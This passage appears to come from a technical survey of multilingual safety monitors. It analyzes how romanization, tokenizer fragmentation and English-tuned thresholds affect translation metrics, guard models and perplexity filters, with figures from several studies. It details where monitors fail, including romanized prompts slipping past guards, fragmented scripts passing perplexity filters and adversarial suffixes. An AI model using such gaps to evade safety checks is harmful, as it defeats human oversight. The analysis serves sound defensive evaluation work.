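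The researchers used 1,400 segments translated from English into each of five Indian languages, all rated for quality by human annotators. They automatically converted the translations and the human reference translations to Latin letters. They kept the original ratings, assuming that changing the script doesn't change a translation's quality. One Malayalam sentence that annotators rated 25 out of 25 scored 94.4 in Malayalam script and 56.2 in Latin letters.

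The table gives COMET's average score and its Spearman correlation with the human ratings. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, and equals 1 when they match perfectly.

| Language | Average score, native script | Average score, romanized | Agreement, native script | Agreement, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 85.7 | 70.6 | 0.590 | 0.341 |
| Tamil | 84.9 | 77.7 | 0.629 | 0.240 |
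| Malayalam | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.651 | 0.460 |
| Marathi | 71.9 | 72.9 | 0.487 | 0.278 |
| Hindi | 71.8 | 68.3 | 0.422 | 0.230 |

Agreement fell in all five languages. In Marathi, translations with the mildest errors lost 3.7 points on average and those with the most severe errors gained 2.6. These changes partly cancelled out, so the overall Marathi average rose by only one point, and a team that checked only average scores would have concluded that Marathi needed no correction. One translation rated 0 out of 25 rose from 36.6 to 62.7. Salvin and Hingmire suggest that romanization erases some Marathi diacritics and so makes bad translations look more like the reference.

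The study also reports that script accounts for 22.9% of the variance in native-script scores. This is weaker evidence than the table because it compares Hindi and Marathi, which use Devanagari, with the other three languages, and the two groups also differed in translation quality. Annotators gave the most severe error grade to 43% of the Hindi and Marathi segments but 13% of the others, so part of the 22.9% probably reflects worse translations. The share fell to 1.5% after romanization, and Salvin and Hingmire take this as confirmation that script was responsible. But romanization also made COMET worse at detecting differences in quality, and that alone would shrink the gap between the groups.

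*XQ-MEval* (2026), which compared translations with the same number of errors, provides better evidence that COMET's scale differs between languages. When every translation had three errors, COMET's scores still had different ranges in different target languages.

Another possible objection to the romanization experiment is that the converter garbled the text, in which case COMET's scores should have changed. Salvin and Hingmire answer that five other translation metrics lost much less agreement on the same converted text. COMET lost between 0.19 and 0.39, while metrics that only compare words or characters lost less than 0.07. This is evidence against garbling but doesn't rule it out, because the same program converted both the translation and the reference, and a consistent mistake would preserve the matches between them. Annotators did not rate the romanized versions.

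The researchers attribute both faults to the tokenizer. Romanized Nepali took fewer tokens than Devanagari in Qwen2.5, but here romanization increased the number of tokens in every language, by between 15% (Gujarati) and 78% (Tamil). Yet the average score fell most for Gujarati, which had the smallest increase in tokens. COMET's underlying model may also have seen little romanized text in training, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that from the effect of the extra tokens.

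### Quantile normalization

To remove the shift, Salvin and Hingmire used quantile normalization, a method that biologists developed to make measurements from different machines comparable. It replaces each score with the score at the same rank in a reference set. Here the reference set was all the native-script scores from the five languages together, and each combination of language and script was a separate group. In a group of n scores, the score with rank r gets the position r/(n + 1), and its new value is whatever score stands at that position in the reference set. The study illustrates this with five romanized Gujarati segments:

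| Rank | Original score | Position | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.07 | 1/6 | 68.21 |
| 2 | 76.41 | 2/6 | 77.27 |
| 3 | 78.14 | 3/6 | 83.14 |
| 4 | 78.24 | 4/6 | 87.58 |
| 5 | 80.33 | 5/6 | 91.48 |

The order survives but the distances don't. The third and fourth segments were 0.10 points apart and are now 4.44 apart.

After normalization, all ten groups had the same range of scores. Spearman correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.300 to 0.399 across the whole pool. It did not change within any group, as the proof implies, because it also depends only on order.

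Adjusting only each language's mean and spread, as *XQ-MEval* proposes, is simpler than quantile normalization and worked about as well. On a held-out half of the romanized segments, pooled agreement was 0.160 with raw scores, 0.298 with quantile normalization and 0.301 with the simpler correction. Agreement within languages stayed at about 0.31 under every method, compared with 0.564 for the same segments in native script.

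Recovering some of that loss requires information beyond the score. Salvin and Hingmire trained a second model on token counts and on how predictable each text was, then tested it on a language left out of its training. The model recovered 17.1% of the lost agreement on average but made results for Marathi worse. It also needs those measurements for the native-script version of each text, and an operator who had that version could score it directly. Converting all text to Latin letters would not solve the problem in this study, because that conversion caused the loss.

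### When the share of harmful text differs

Quantile normalization assumes that the groups are alike in quality and that any difference in their scores is measurement error. Salvin and Hingmire warn that it would erase a true difference in quality. Their data only partly meet the assumption, because 661 of the 1,400 Marathi segments had the most severe error grade, compared with 35 of the Gujarati segments.

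For a safety monitor, the equivalent assumption is that every script carries the same share of harmful text. This could easily be false, for example if people use Latin letters for private chat and the native script for formal writing. Consider a monitor that makes no errors in three scripts, with 1,000 messages in each. The first script contains 100 harmful messages, and the threshold flags exactly those. An operator then normalizes the other two scripts to match the first, so the monitor flags the top 100 messages in each of them as well:

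| Script | Harmful messages | Flagged after normalization | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (reference) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Third | 300 | 100 | 0 | 200 |

The false-positive rate rises from zero to 9% in the second script, and the miss rate rises from zero to 67% in the third. The AUROC within each script is still 1, so it doesn't reveal these errors. Matching the mean and spread of the scores has the same weakness, as does any rule that makes the monitor flag the same percentage of messages in every script.

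Biologists have run into this problem with real differences between tissues. Zhao, Wong and Goh (2020), in *How to do quantile normalization correctly for gene expression data analyses*, added artificial differences to protein measurements from kidney tissue and checked whether a statistical test could find them. When 80% of the proteins differed between two classes of sample, the test had an F-score of 0.93 without normalization (1 is perfect). Normalizing all the samples together reduced it to 0.46, while normalizing each class separately gave 0.94. That solution wouldn't work for a monitor, because normalizing harmful and harmless messages separately requires already knowing which are harmful.

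The scores alone are not enough to check whether the assumption holds. *quantro*, a software package for genomics, tests whether groups differ so much that normalizing them together would be a mistake. A similar test on a monitor's scores could detect a difference between two scripts, but not whether the script or the messages caused it.

Setting each threshold with text whose label is already known is safer. Nemecek and colleagues used only text without watermarks, and a monitor's developers could similarly use only harmless messages in each script. The resulting false-positive rate doesn't depend on how much of the text in that script is harmful, as long as the sample resembles the harmless messages the monitor will process. Romanized Hindi needs its own sample, even though it uses Latin letters like English. A few labeled examples may be enough to reset a probe's threshold.

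Comparing monitors with one another does not replace labels. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) correct language models that grade other models' work by finding where one grader differs from the rest in a particular language. They point out that if every grader scored Swahili five points too low, their method would not correct the error. Monitors trained mainly on English could easily share such a shift.

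## Guard models and text classifiers

Some guard models are encoders with a classification layer on top, and others are language models that write their verdict as text. Both learn what counts as harmful from labeled examples.

### From tokens to a verdict

An encoder is a language model that processes a whole text at once instead of generating one. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Its layers then update every vector using the tokens on both sides, so the vector for "shoot" in a message about cameras differs from the one in a message about guns. The classification layer uses one vector representing the whole text to compute a number for each label. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities.

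Suppose a classifier assigns 2 to Safe, 0.5 to Offensive, 0 to Harmful and −1 to Severe. The softmax raises *e* to each number and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.035. If the classifier returns only the most probable label, it passes the message as safe. An operator who adds the probabilities of the three unsafe labels gets 0.29 and could flag the message with a threshold of 0.25.

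A generative guard is a chat model further trained on labeled conversations. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* receives a description of the task, a list of harm categories, the conversation and the required answer format. It writes a safety label and a category, and the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" can serve as a score. A streaming version instead adds a classification layer to the language model and applies it at every token of a response.

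Training a generative guard raises the probability of the correct verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open guard for prompts, gives the usual loss for a message x and a verdict with tokens y₁, …, y_T:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

If the verdict is one token, the loss is 0.69 when the guard gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 when it gives 0.99. The loss doesn't include terms for the message's tokens, so the guard learns about them only through their effect on the verdict.

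### Where script enters

Fragmentation could hurt a guard in one way by making harmful words harder to learn. If "poison" is a single token, every labeled example about poison trains the guard on the same vector. A word split into single bytes has no vector of its own, and its bytes also occur in many harmless words, so later layers have to recognize the combination. Romanized words have a different problem, because their pieces also appear in unrelated English words. This explanation is plausible, but studies of guard models rarely test it separately from the amount of training data.

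The training data usually covers one script per language. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained guards on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, of which 1.47 million were machine translations of an English dataset. The other 0.43 million came from real chat logs, which may include some romanized text. The instructions to the translation model in *HaloGuard 1.0* require Devanagari for Hindi and forbid romanized text. A guard trained this way may get thousands of examples of harmful Hindi requests but none in the Latin script, which many Hindi speakers use when typing.

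Translation also introduces errors, and they are worst in the languages with the least data. The translation models used for *HaloGuard 1.0* typically refused to translate 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts for each language. One refusal, in Swahili, got past the filter and ended up in the data as a harmless prompt. When another model was used to check harmful Amharic translations, it rejected 29 out of 30 that were accurate according to other checks, so the developers turned that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

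Many classifiers truncate their input to a fixed number of tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, a 200-word English message takes 260 tokens, which fits within a 512-token limit. Hindi needs about 5.3 tokens per English word with Qwen2.5's tokenizer, so a Hindi translation of the same message would take about 1,060. The classifier would process only the first 48% of the translation, and a harmful request in the last paragraph would have no effect on the score.

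A larger window postpones the problem. With the 1,200-token limit used to train *HaloGuard 1.0*, the cutoff comes after about 920 words of English, or the equivalent of 226 English words in the fragmented text. For longer inputs, the developers suggest classifying overlapping windows separately and flagging the whole input if any window is unsafe. In the example, with 512-token windows that advance by 256 tokens, the Hindi message needs four windows, compared with one for English. The extra windows require more computation and can raise false positives. If each window had a 2% chance of a false alarm, four independent windows would have a 7.8% chance of at least one. The true increase would be smaller because overlapping windows are not independent.

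### The same Bangla prompts in three forms

The most direct evidence on how script affects guard models comes from BanglaShield (Kabir et al., October 2026), which compared the same requests in Bengali script, in Latin letters and in a code-mixed form. Kabir and colleagues collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six public datasets and set aside 2,049 for testing, of which 1,351 were unsafe. A translation model romanized each prompt, with instructions to change only the script. For the code-mixed version, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones.

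The researchers asked six general language models to sort every prompt into four levels, from Safe to Severe. They also ran three guard models, which return only safe or unsafe, and trained their own classifier, a 237-million-parameter encoder. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts each system passed as safe and the share of safe prompts it flagged. The false-positive rates in the last row are estimates calculated from the classifier's published scores.

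| System | Missed, Bengali script | Missed, code-mixed | Missed, romanized | False positives, Bengali script | False positives, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
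| BanglaShield encoder | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Romanization raised the miss rate of all six language models, but by very different amounts. Command A+'s rate rose from 49.2% to 87.8%, while Gemma 4's rose only from 47.4% to 49.1%. Code-mixing had a much smaller effect, perhaps because most of the words stayed in Bengali script.

Llama Guard 3 is worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in romanized Bangla than in Bengali script. It misses fewer unsafe prompts in romanized text, but it flags almost twenty times as many safe ones. If an operator had kept the prompts in Bengali script and flagged a random 19% of those the guard passed, the false-positive rate would have been 19.8%, the same as on romanized text, and the miss rate would have fallen to 46.4%, lower than on romanized text. Bangla is not one of the eight languages that *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety classifiers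 for Polish, lists as supported by Llama Guard.

On romanized text, PolyGuard missed more unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged more safe ones, which also suggests that it became worse at telling the two apart. IndicGuard, built for ten Indian languages, flagged fewer unsafe prompts and fewer safe ones. Part of its drop in performance could therefore be a shift in scores that a lower threshold would correct, but the safe and unsafe labels alone aren't enough to tell.

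Some of the prompts' labels are questionable, but each prompt keeps its label in every form, so the changes in miss rate between forms are more reliable than the miss rates themselves. Kabir and colleagues assigned the labels by rule from the categories of the original datasets, and one rule marks everything in a "mental health" category as harmful. Another 314 of the 1,351 unsafe prompts are offensive but don't ask for harmful help. A guard that passes these isn't clearly wrong, since the researchers expect a useful answer to them in a separate test of the models' replies.

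Romanization has just as strong an effect on the most serious requests. PolyGuard missed 16.2% of the Severe prompts in Bengali script and 44.5% in Latin letters. IndicGuard's miss rate rose from 16.4% to 51.5%, while Llama Guard 3's barely changed, from 36.5% to 36.9%.

The study also estimated how much harm would get through with each guard as an input filter. The six language models complied with 35.8% of Harmful and Severe requests in Bengali script when no guard was in place, and with 19.6% behind PolyGuard. For romanized requests, the figures were 34.0% and 22.5%. The increase behind PolyGuard is much smaller than the rise in its miss rate, partly because two of the models often failed to help with romanized requests. Command A+ complied with 32.0% of harmful requests in Bengali script and only 17.8% in Latin letters. By contrast, GPT-4.1 mini's compliance behind PolyGuard rose from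 20.3% in Bengali script to 32.4% in Latin letters. A guard's weakness on romanized text therefore matters most when the model behind it understands that text well. The compliance figures are rough because the two language models that judged the replies agreed only 48.2% of the time on whether a model had complied, and a third settled the disagreements.

### How good is the small encoder?

The encoder has by far the lowest miss rate in the table, at 1% or less, but the test makes this easy to achieve. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 are negative product reviews that a program turned into customer support requests using fixed templates. They contain complaints about things like packaging and sizes, and nothing that resembles a harmful request. The encoder also trained on thousands of prompts from the same six sources as the test prompts, while the other systems did not.

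The miss rate proves little. A trivial classifier that recognized only the product complaints and called everything else unsafe would miss no unsafe prompts. Its false-positive rate would be 17.5% (122 of 698), and its accuracy in telling safe from unsafe would be 94%.

The encoder does better than this rule, but by less than its overall scores suggest. It labeled every product complaint correctly in all three forms, so its false positives all come from the other 122 safe prompts, the only ones that resemble what people ask a chatbot. Its published scores imply about 17 errors among these prompts in Bengali script and about 23 in Latin letters, which are false-positive rates of roughly 14% and 19%. Even these prompts may not include many hard negatives, which are harmless prompts written to look harmful. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 138 safe prompts in Latin letters, so it must have flagged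 at least 16 of the product complaints.

The same translation model romanized both the training and test prompts, so the encoder could have learned that model's spelling patterns. People spell romanized Bangla in many ways, and the researchers did not test the encoder on prompts that people had typed in Latin letters themselves. They also trained it only once, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

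### Training on several written forms

The study's training experiment is more informative than its headline result. Kabir and colleagues trained the same encoder on one written form at a time and tested it on all three. They report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the four safety levels. F1 combines the share of the encoder's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

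| Training text | Tested on Bengali script | Tested on romanized | Tested on code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script | 87.2 | 39.4 | 76.3 |
| Romanized | 44.7 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| Code-mixed | 81.2 | 42.9 | 85.9 |
| All three | 87.8 | 84.4 | 88.3 |

An encoder trained only on Bengali script did poorly on the same kinds of requests in Latin letters, and the reverse was also true. Learning to detect harm in one script hardly helped in the other, even though the base model, MuRIL, had seen pairs of native and transliterated text in pretraining.

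With the tokenizer unchanged, switching the training text from Bengali script to Latin letters raised the score on romanized text from 39.4 to 80.2, so most of this classifier's failure came from a lack of labeled romanized examples. When trained and tested on the same script, the encoder scored 87.2 on Bengali script and 80.2 on romanized text. Token boundaries could explain at most this 7-point difference, which also includes the effect of any information lost in conversion. The machine-made spelling probably makes the romanized score too high, so the true difference may be larger.

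Training on all three forms gave the best result on each form. This used three times as many examples, though they came from the same 7,172 requests. The result is encouraging for developers because converting existing labeled data is much cheaper than collecting new data. How well this approach works on real messages depends on how closely the converted text matches what people type.

### Urdu and its English translation

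In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) used translation to look for a similar problem in Urdu. Five language models, none of them current, labeled social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Each model also translated every post into English and labeled its own translation. They measured how often the two labels differed and how often a model flagged only the English version.

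| Model | Label differs | Flagged only in English | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% | 21.7% |

The last column, the difference between the other two, covers posts that a model flagged only in Urdu and posts that it labeled hateful in one language and offensive in the other. For every model, these outnumber the posts flagged only in English, so most inconsistencies were not cases of a model failing to flag a post in Urdu that it had flagged in English. A post flagged only in English isn't always a true miss either, because the measure doesn't use the human labels and the model's English classification may be the wrong one.

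The comparison changes both language and script, so it can't isolate the effect of either. Translation also adds variation. On a subset of 125 posts, Kara-Isitt and colleagues replaced the models' own translations with ones from Google Translate and from NLLB-200, an open translation model. Each of the three models they retested labeled the two English versions differently for 14% to 23% of posts. Changing the translator changed about as many labels as switching from Urdu to English, so much of what the study measures could be sensitivity to wording. This also matters for operators who translate messages before classifying them.

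In the study, labels were most stable on Roman Urdu and on code-mixed Roman Urdu and English. This seems to contradict the Bangla results, but these posts come from separate datasets and are not romanized copies of the posts in Arabic script. The code-mixed posts were also labeled for emotions rather than harm. Stable labels aren't necessarily accurate, since a model that called every post normal, in any language, would never change a label. Posts in Latin letters also make up 41% of the data behind the table, so its figures don't describe Arabic script alone.

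### What guard models report for each language

Developers often advertise how many languages a guard supports, but support can mean very different things. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, *HaloGuard 1.0* describes training data in 46, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports support for 119 languages and dialects. Chinese makes up 26.6% of Qwen3Guard's safety training data and English 21.9%, while all languages outside the 13 most common in the data make up 5.6% combined. The developers translated their data into 15 additional languages, so support for most of the 119 seems to depend on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned about them.

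The same report gives F1 scores by language on RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic prompts. Operators choose how to treat Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. The strict setting counts it as unsafe and the loose setting counts it as safe. These are the scores of the largest version, with 8 billion parameters:

| Language (script) | Strict | Loose | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Latin) | 88.9 | 77.4 | 11.5 |
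| Italian (Latin) | 88.0 | 74.7 | 13.3 |
| English (Latin) | 92.1 | 74.8 | 17.3 |
| Indonesian (Latin) | 75.3 | 54.9 | 20.4 |
| French (Latin) | 90.8 | 68.9 | 21.9 |
| Russian (Cyrillic) | 91.9 | 68.0 | 23.9 |
| Chinese (Chinese) | 90.6 | 62.4 | 28.2 |
| Korean (Hangul) | 86.2 | 54.9 | 31.3 |
| Japanese (Japanese) | 91.3 | 53.9 | 37.4 |
| Arabic (Arabic) | 88.4 | 43.5 | 44.9 |

Under the strict setting, script makes little difference, and the lowest-scoring language uses the Latin script. Switching to the loose setting lowers the score of every non-Latin-script language more than that of any Latin-script language. This is probably because the guard more often labels toxic prompts in these languages controversial when it would label them unsafe in English, which resembles a shift in its scores. Ten languages are too few to attribute the difference to script, since these languages also differ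 from English in vocabulary and grammar. On another benchmark, which tests model responses, scores under the two settings are within two points of each other in every listed language.

Guards trained mainly on English show much larger gaps on the same prompts. WildGuard scored 93.9 in English, 80.3 in Spanish and 17.3 in Arabic. It scored 41.5 in Indonesian, lower than in Japanese (53.1) or Russian (63.9), so sharing a script with English did not guarantee good results. *SingGuard* (2026), a report on a newer guard, also describes guards that flag too few unsafe multilingual prompts. The newer guard's 8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 88.7 over RTP-LX and PolyGuard's prompt benchmark.

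Guard model rankings depend heavily on the test. In the multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard averaged 87.1 in its loose setting and 78.9 in its strict one. WildGuard scored 78.0 in Arabic. Benchmarks draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places, and a guard will look more accurate on a benchmark that draws it where the guard does.

Sabadin and colleagues use harder tests, which check whether a guard ranks implicitly hateful sentences above harmless ones with similar wording. In English, the largest Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.84 and PolyGuard 0.87. In Arabic, written in its usual script, both scored 0.59. A shortage of Arabic safety data doesn't easily explain Qwen3Guard's low score, because Arabic makes up 4.7% of its training data and Spanish, where it scored 0.81, only 2.7%. Going from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the largest raised the average AUROC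 from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and not at all in romanized Hindi. These guards were built to check requests to a chatbot, so hate speech is outside their intended task.

Code-mixed text reduces guard performance less than full translation does, at least in tests by Kumar and colleagues. On one safety dataset, PolyGuard's F1 was 87.9 in English, 85.1 on a code-mixed version and 83.0 on a full translation. Part of a code-mixed message is still in English, which may be enough to identify its topic.

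### False positives outside English

A guard that can't read a text well may also flag too much of it. The developers of *HaloGuard 1.0* discovered this during training. Their first multilingual dataset contained translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It was almost certain that the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. The developers then translated a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt, which reduced the problem but did not remove it:

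| Language group | False positives, small model | False positives, large model | Missed, small model | Missed, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |

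The last two groups probably contain one language each, Hindi and Thai. These are the only Indic and Southeast Asian languages in PolyGuard's 17-language benchmark, and the published overall averages match these rows exactly if that benchmark was the test. The guard flagged about two-thirds of harmless Hindi prompts. It also missed more harmful prompts in Hindi and Thai than in the other groups, so raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more harmful prompts.

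*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem to training data, arguing that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups had the smallest shares of harmful examples, but its own figures contradict this. Harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard did about as well as in English. Fragmentation is a possible cause, since Hindi and Thai both use scripts that write vowels as marks, but two languages are too few to establish this, and poor translations could have the same effect.

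*HaloGuard 2.0*, a newer guard, has far fewer false alarms, though on a different task, judging responses instead of prompts. Its multilingual version made 1,482 false positives and 360 misses on 29,053 responses in 17 languages. Since 16.6% of the responses were unsafe, the false-positive rate was about 6% and the miss rate about 7.5%. These rates are averages over all 17 languages, so they could still be high in one or two of them.

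The changes are smaller for guards that check the behavior of AI agents. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) pooled results from five small general-purpose guards and found that in low-resource languages, false positives rose by 0.9 percentage points and the share of unsafe cases caught fell by the same amount. Individual guards varied more. One with 4 billion parameters changed its verdict on 10.8% of cases in Swahili and 11.1% in Amharic. Swahili uses Latin letters and Amharic uses Ge'ez script, so script seems to have made little difference in this pair. But Amharic was the only language in the study with a non-Latin script, so the study can't separate the effect of script from that of scarce training data.

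## Perplexity and other monitors built on token probabilities

A perplexity filter averages log-probability over the tokens in a text, so its score depends on how the tokenizer splits the script.

### How a perplexity filter works

A perplexity filter runs a prompt through a language model, averages the surprisal of the tokens, and flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold. Researchers proposed such filters in 2023 to catch adversarial suffixes, which are near-gibberish strings that a search program adds to a harmful request to make a model comply.

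Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored 1,407 attack prompts of this kind with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Most harmless prompts in proper English scored far lower, but a few harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were typically single words or short phrases containing non-English tokens, formulas, code or misspellings. In a short prompt, one or two rare tokens can dominate the average.

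The best single perplexity threshold, 997, scored 87.2% on a measure that gives extra weight to catching attacks. A classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length scored 94.2%. It still missed all 23 human-written manipulative prompts in the test set, because those read like ordinary text.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests in English. They also tested a windowed filter, which checks each run of ten tokens separately and flags the prompt if any run's average is above the threshold, so a short strange passage can trigger the filter even in a long prompt. Both versions caught almost every suffix attack. Averaged over five models, the plain filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions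 and the windowed filter 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to block and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses.

A ten-token window also covers different amounts of text in different languages. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, it holds about eight English words but only one and a half Nepali words.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also reports that a perplexity filter worked very well on gibberish and poorly on readable attacks. Google expects the filter to raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. The filter can run with almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities.

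### Four measures of the same text

Let a text have n tokens t₁, …, tₙ, c characters and b bytes. Its total surprisal is

S = −Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The unit is the nat, which is what surprisal comes to with natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. The three common averages differ only in what they divide by:

- perplexity = exp(S / n)
- bits per character = S / (c × ln 2)
- bits per byte = S / (b × ln 2)

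The table applies them to three invented versions of one sentence, each 60 characters long. The model predicts English much better than Hindi, so both Hindi versions have higher total surprisal.

| | English | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal (nats) | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Tokens | 15 | 60 | 18 |
| Surprisal per token | 4 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 54.6 | 4.5 | 148.4 |
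| Bytes | 60 | 180 | 60 |
| Bits per byte | 1.44 | 0.72 | 2.16 |
| Bits per character | 1.44 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

Perplexity rises only when total surprisal grows by a larger factor than the number of tokens. The Devanagari version is harder for the model than the English one, with one and a half times the total surprisal, but it has four times as many tokens, so its perplexity is only a twelfth as high. The romanized version has the same total surprisal as the Devanagari version but 33 times the perplexity, because it has fewer tokens.

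Bits per byte also makes the Devanagari text look easier than the English, because each Devanagari character takes three bytes. Bits per character ranks the three versions correctly, but only because they have the same number of characters. A Chinese translation with the same total surprisal as the English might need only 20 characters, which would give it three times as many bits per character.

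### Why fragments are easy to predict

Surprisal per token can be low even in a language that the model barely knows, because most of the bytes in a fragmented text carry little information. In UTF-8, for example, every character in the main Devanagari block begins with the same byte, the second byte has two possible values, and the third has 64.

Suppose a tokenizer splits Devanagari into single bytes, and a model has learned nothing about Hindi except which byte sequences encode Devanagari characters. It assigns equal probability to each of the 128 characters in the block, so each character has a surprisal of ln 128, or 4.85 nats. Each character takes three tokens, so the average surprisal is 1.62 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of about 5.

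GPT-2, a model trained on English, behaves much like this. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, ran it on translations of the same sentences. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Language | Perplexity | Total surprisal per sentence (nats) | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.8 | 99 | 25 |
| Chinese | 32.8 | 278 | 80 |
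| Arabic | 12.2 | 251 | 100 |
| Russian | 9.5 | 249 | 110 |

GPT-2 does best in English and worst in Russian on tests of grammar, even though its perplexity is lowest in Russian and highest in English. It gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability 97% of the time in English and 43% of the time in Russian. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

### A threshold set on English

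A perplexity filter could miss strange text in another script. To exceed a perplexity of 1,000, a text must average more than 6.9 nats per token. An English sentence of 25 tokens reaches this threshold at about 176 nats, 1.8 times its usual total. A Russian sentence of 110 tokens reaches it at about 763 nats, 3.1 times its usual total, so the Russian text must be much stranger before the filter reacts.

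A perplexity filter is likely to make the opposite error, flagging harmless text, when unfamiliar words break into short Latin-letter pieces instead of bytes. Each piece is a common token in an unexpected place, so its surprisal is high. The high perplexity of romanized Sinhala, mentioned earlier, fits this pattern. A filter with a threshold set on English text could block a harmless romanized message but pass gibberish in the same language's own script.

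A separate threshold for Russian would correct for a shift in scores, but it wouldn't help if the model predicts Russian so poorly that it gives ordinary and garbled text similar probabilities.

A filter in current use has both risks. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the documentation for a software library that adds safeguards to chatbots, describes two checks that use the larger GPT-2 model. The suffix check flags a prompt if the perplexity of its beginning or end exceeds 1,845.65. The length check flags a prompt if its length divided by its perplexity exceeds 89.79. High values are typical of long, fluent prompts written to manipulate a model. At that threshold, the check catches 31% of such prompts and wrongly flags 7.4% of others.

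Low perplexity makes a prompt less likely to trip the suffix check and more likely to trip the length check. A prompt with GPT-2's average perplexity for English trips the length check at a length of about 4,470, while one with the Russian average trips it at about 850. These numbers come from the smaller GPT-2, so they are only a rough guide to the larger model.

NVIDIA states that both checks are for English only and will give significantly more false positives on other text, but it publishes no measurements by language. The arithmetic supports this warning for the length check. For the suffix check, misses seem at least as likely as false alarms in heavily fragmented scripts. It also examines only texts with more than 20 space-separated words, so it would skip many messages in Chinese or Thai.

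### Fifty models in ten languages

GPT-2 had more training on English and also splits it into fewer tokens, so the GPT-2 comparison mixes the two effects. The main experiment in *Apples to Apples?* removes the difference in training. It used 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes, from about 8,000 to 82,000 entries. The training texts were translations of one another, with about 20 million words per language. The researchers then ranked the models by several measures on translated test sentences and checked whether text length alone could predict the ranking.

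| Measure | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Number of tokens | −0.93 |
| Bits per byte | Number of bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | Number of characters | −0.81 |
| Total surprisal | Number of tokens | −0.19 |
| Total surprisal | Number of bytes | 0.14 |
| Total surprisal | Number of characters | −0.38 |

Higher token counts almost always went with lower perplexity. None of the correlations for total surprisal was statistically significant. Chinese, which needs few characters and bytes, ranked last on both bits per character and bits per byte.

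Much of the −0.93 comes from vocabulary size rather than script, since models with smaller vocabularies produced more tokens and had the lowest perplexities in every language. Each model had also trained on the language it was tested on, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a monitor would handle an unfamiliar script.

The same study also ran a test closer to that case, using BLOOM, an open multilingual model whose training text was 31.3% English, 18.3% Chinese and less than 1% Arabic, with no Russian. Russian ranked best of the four by perplexity. Only total surprisal ranked the languages in order of their training shares.

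Total surprisal has been controversial because the same sentence can have several translations with different probabilities. Poelman and de Lhoneux had argued that this makes rankings based on it unreliable. In response, the study compared English with two independent German translations. Total surprisal gave the same ranking with both, while the ranking by perplexity depended on the translation. The researchers also acknowledge that languages may differ in how much information a sentence carries, a difference that no measure of this kind can remove.

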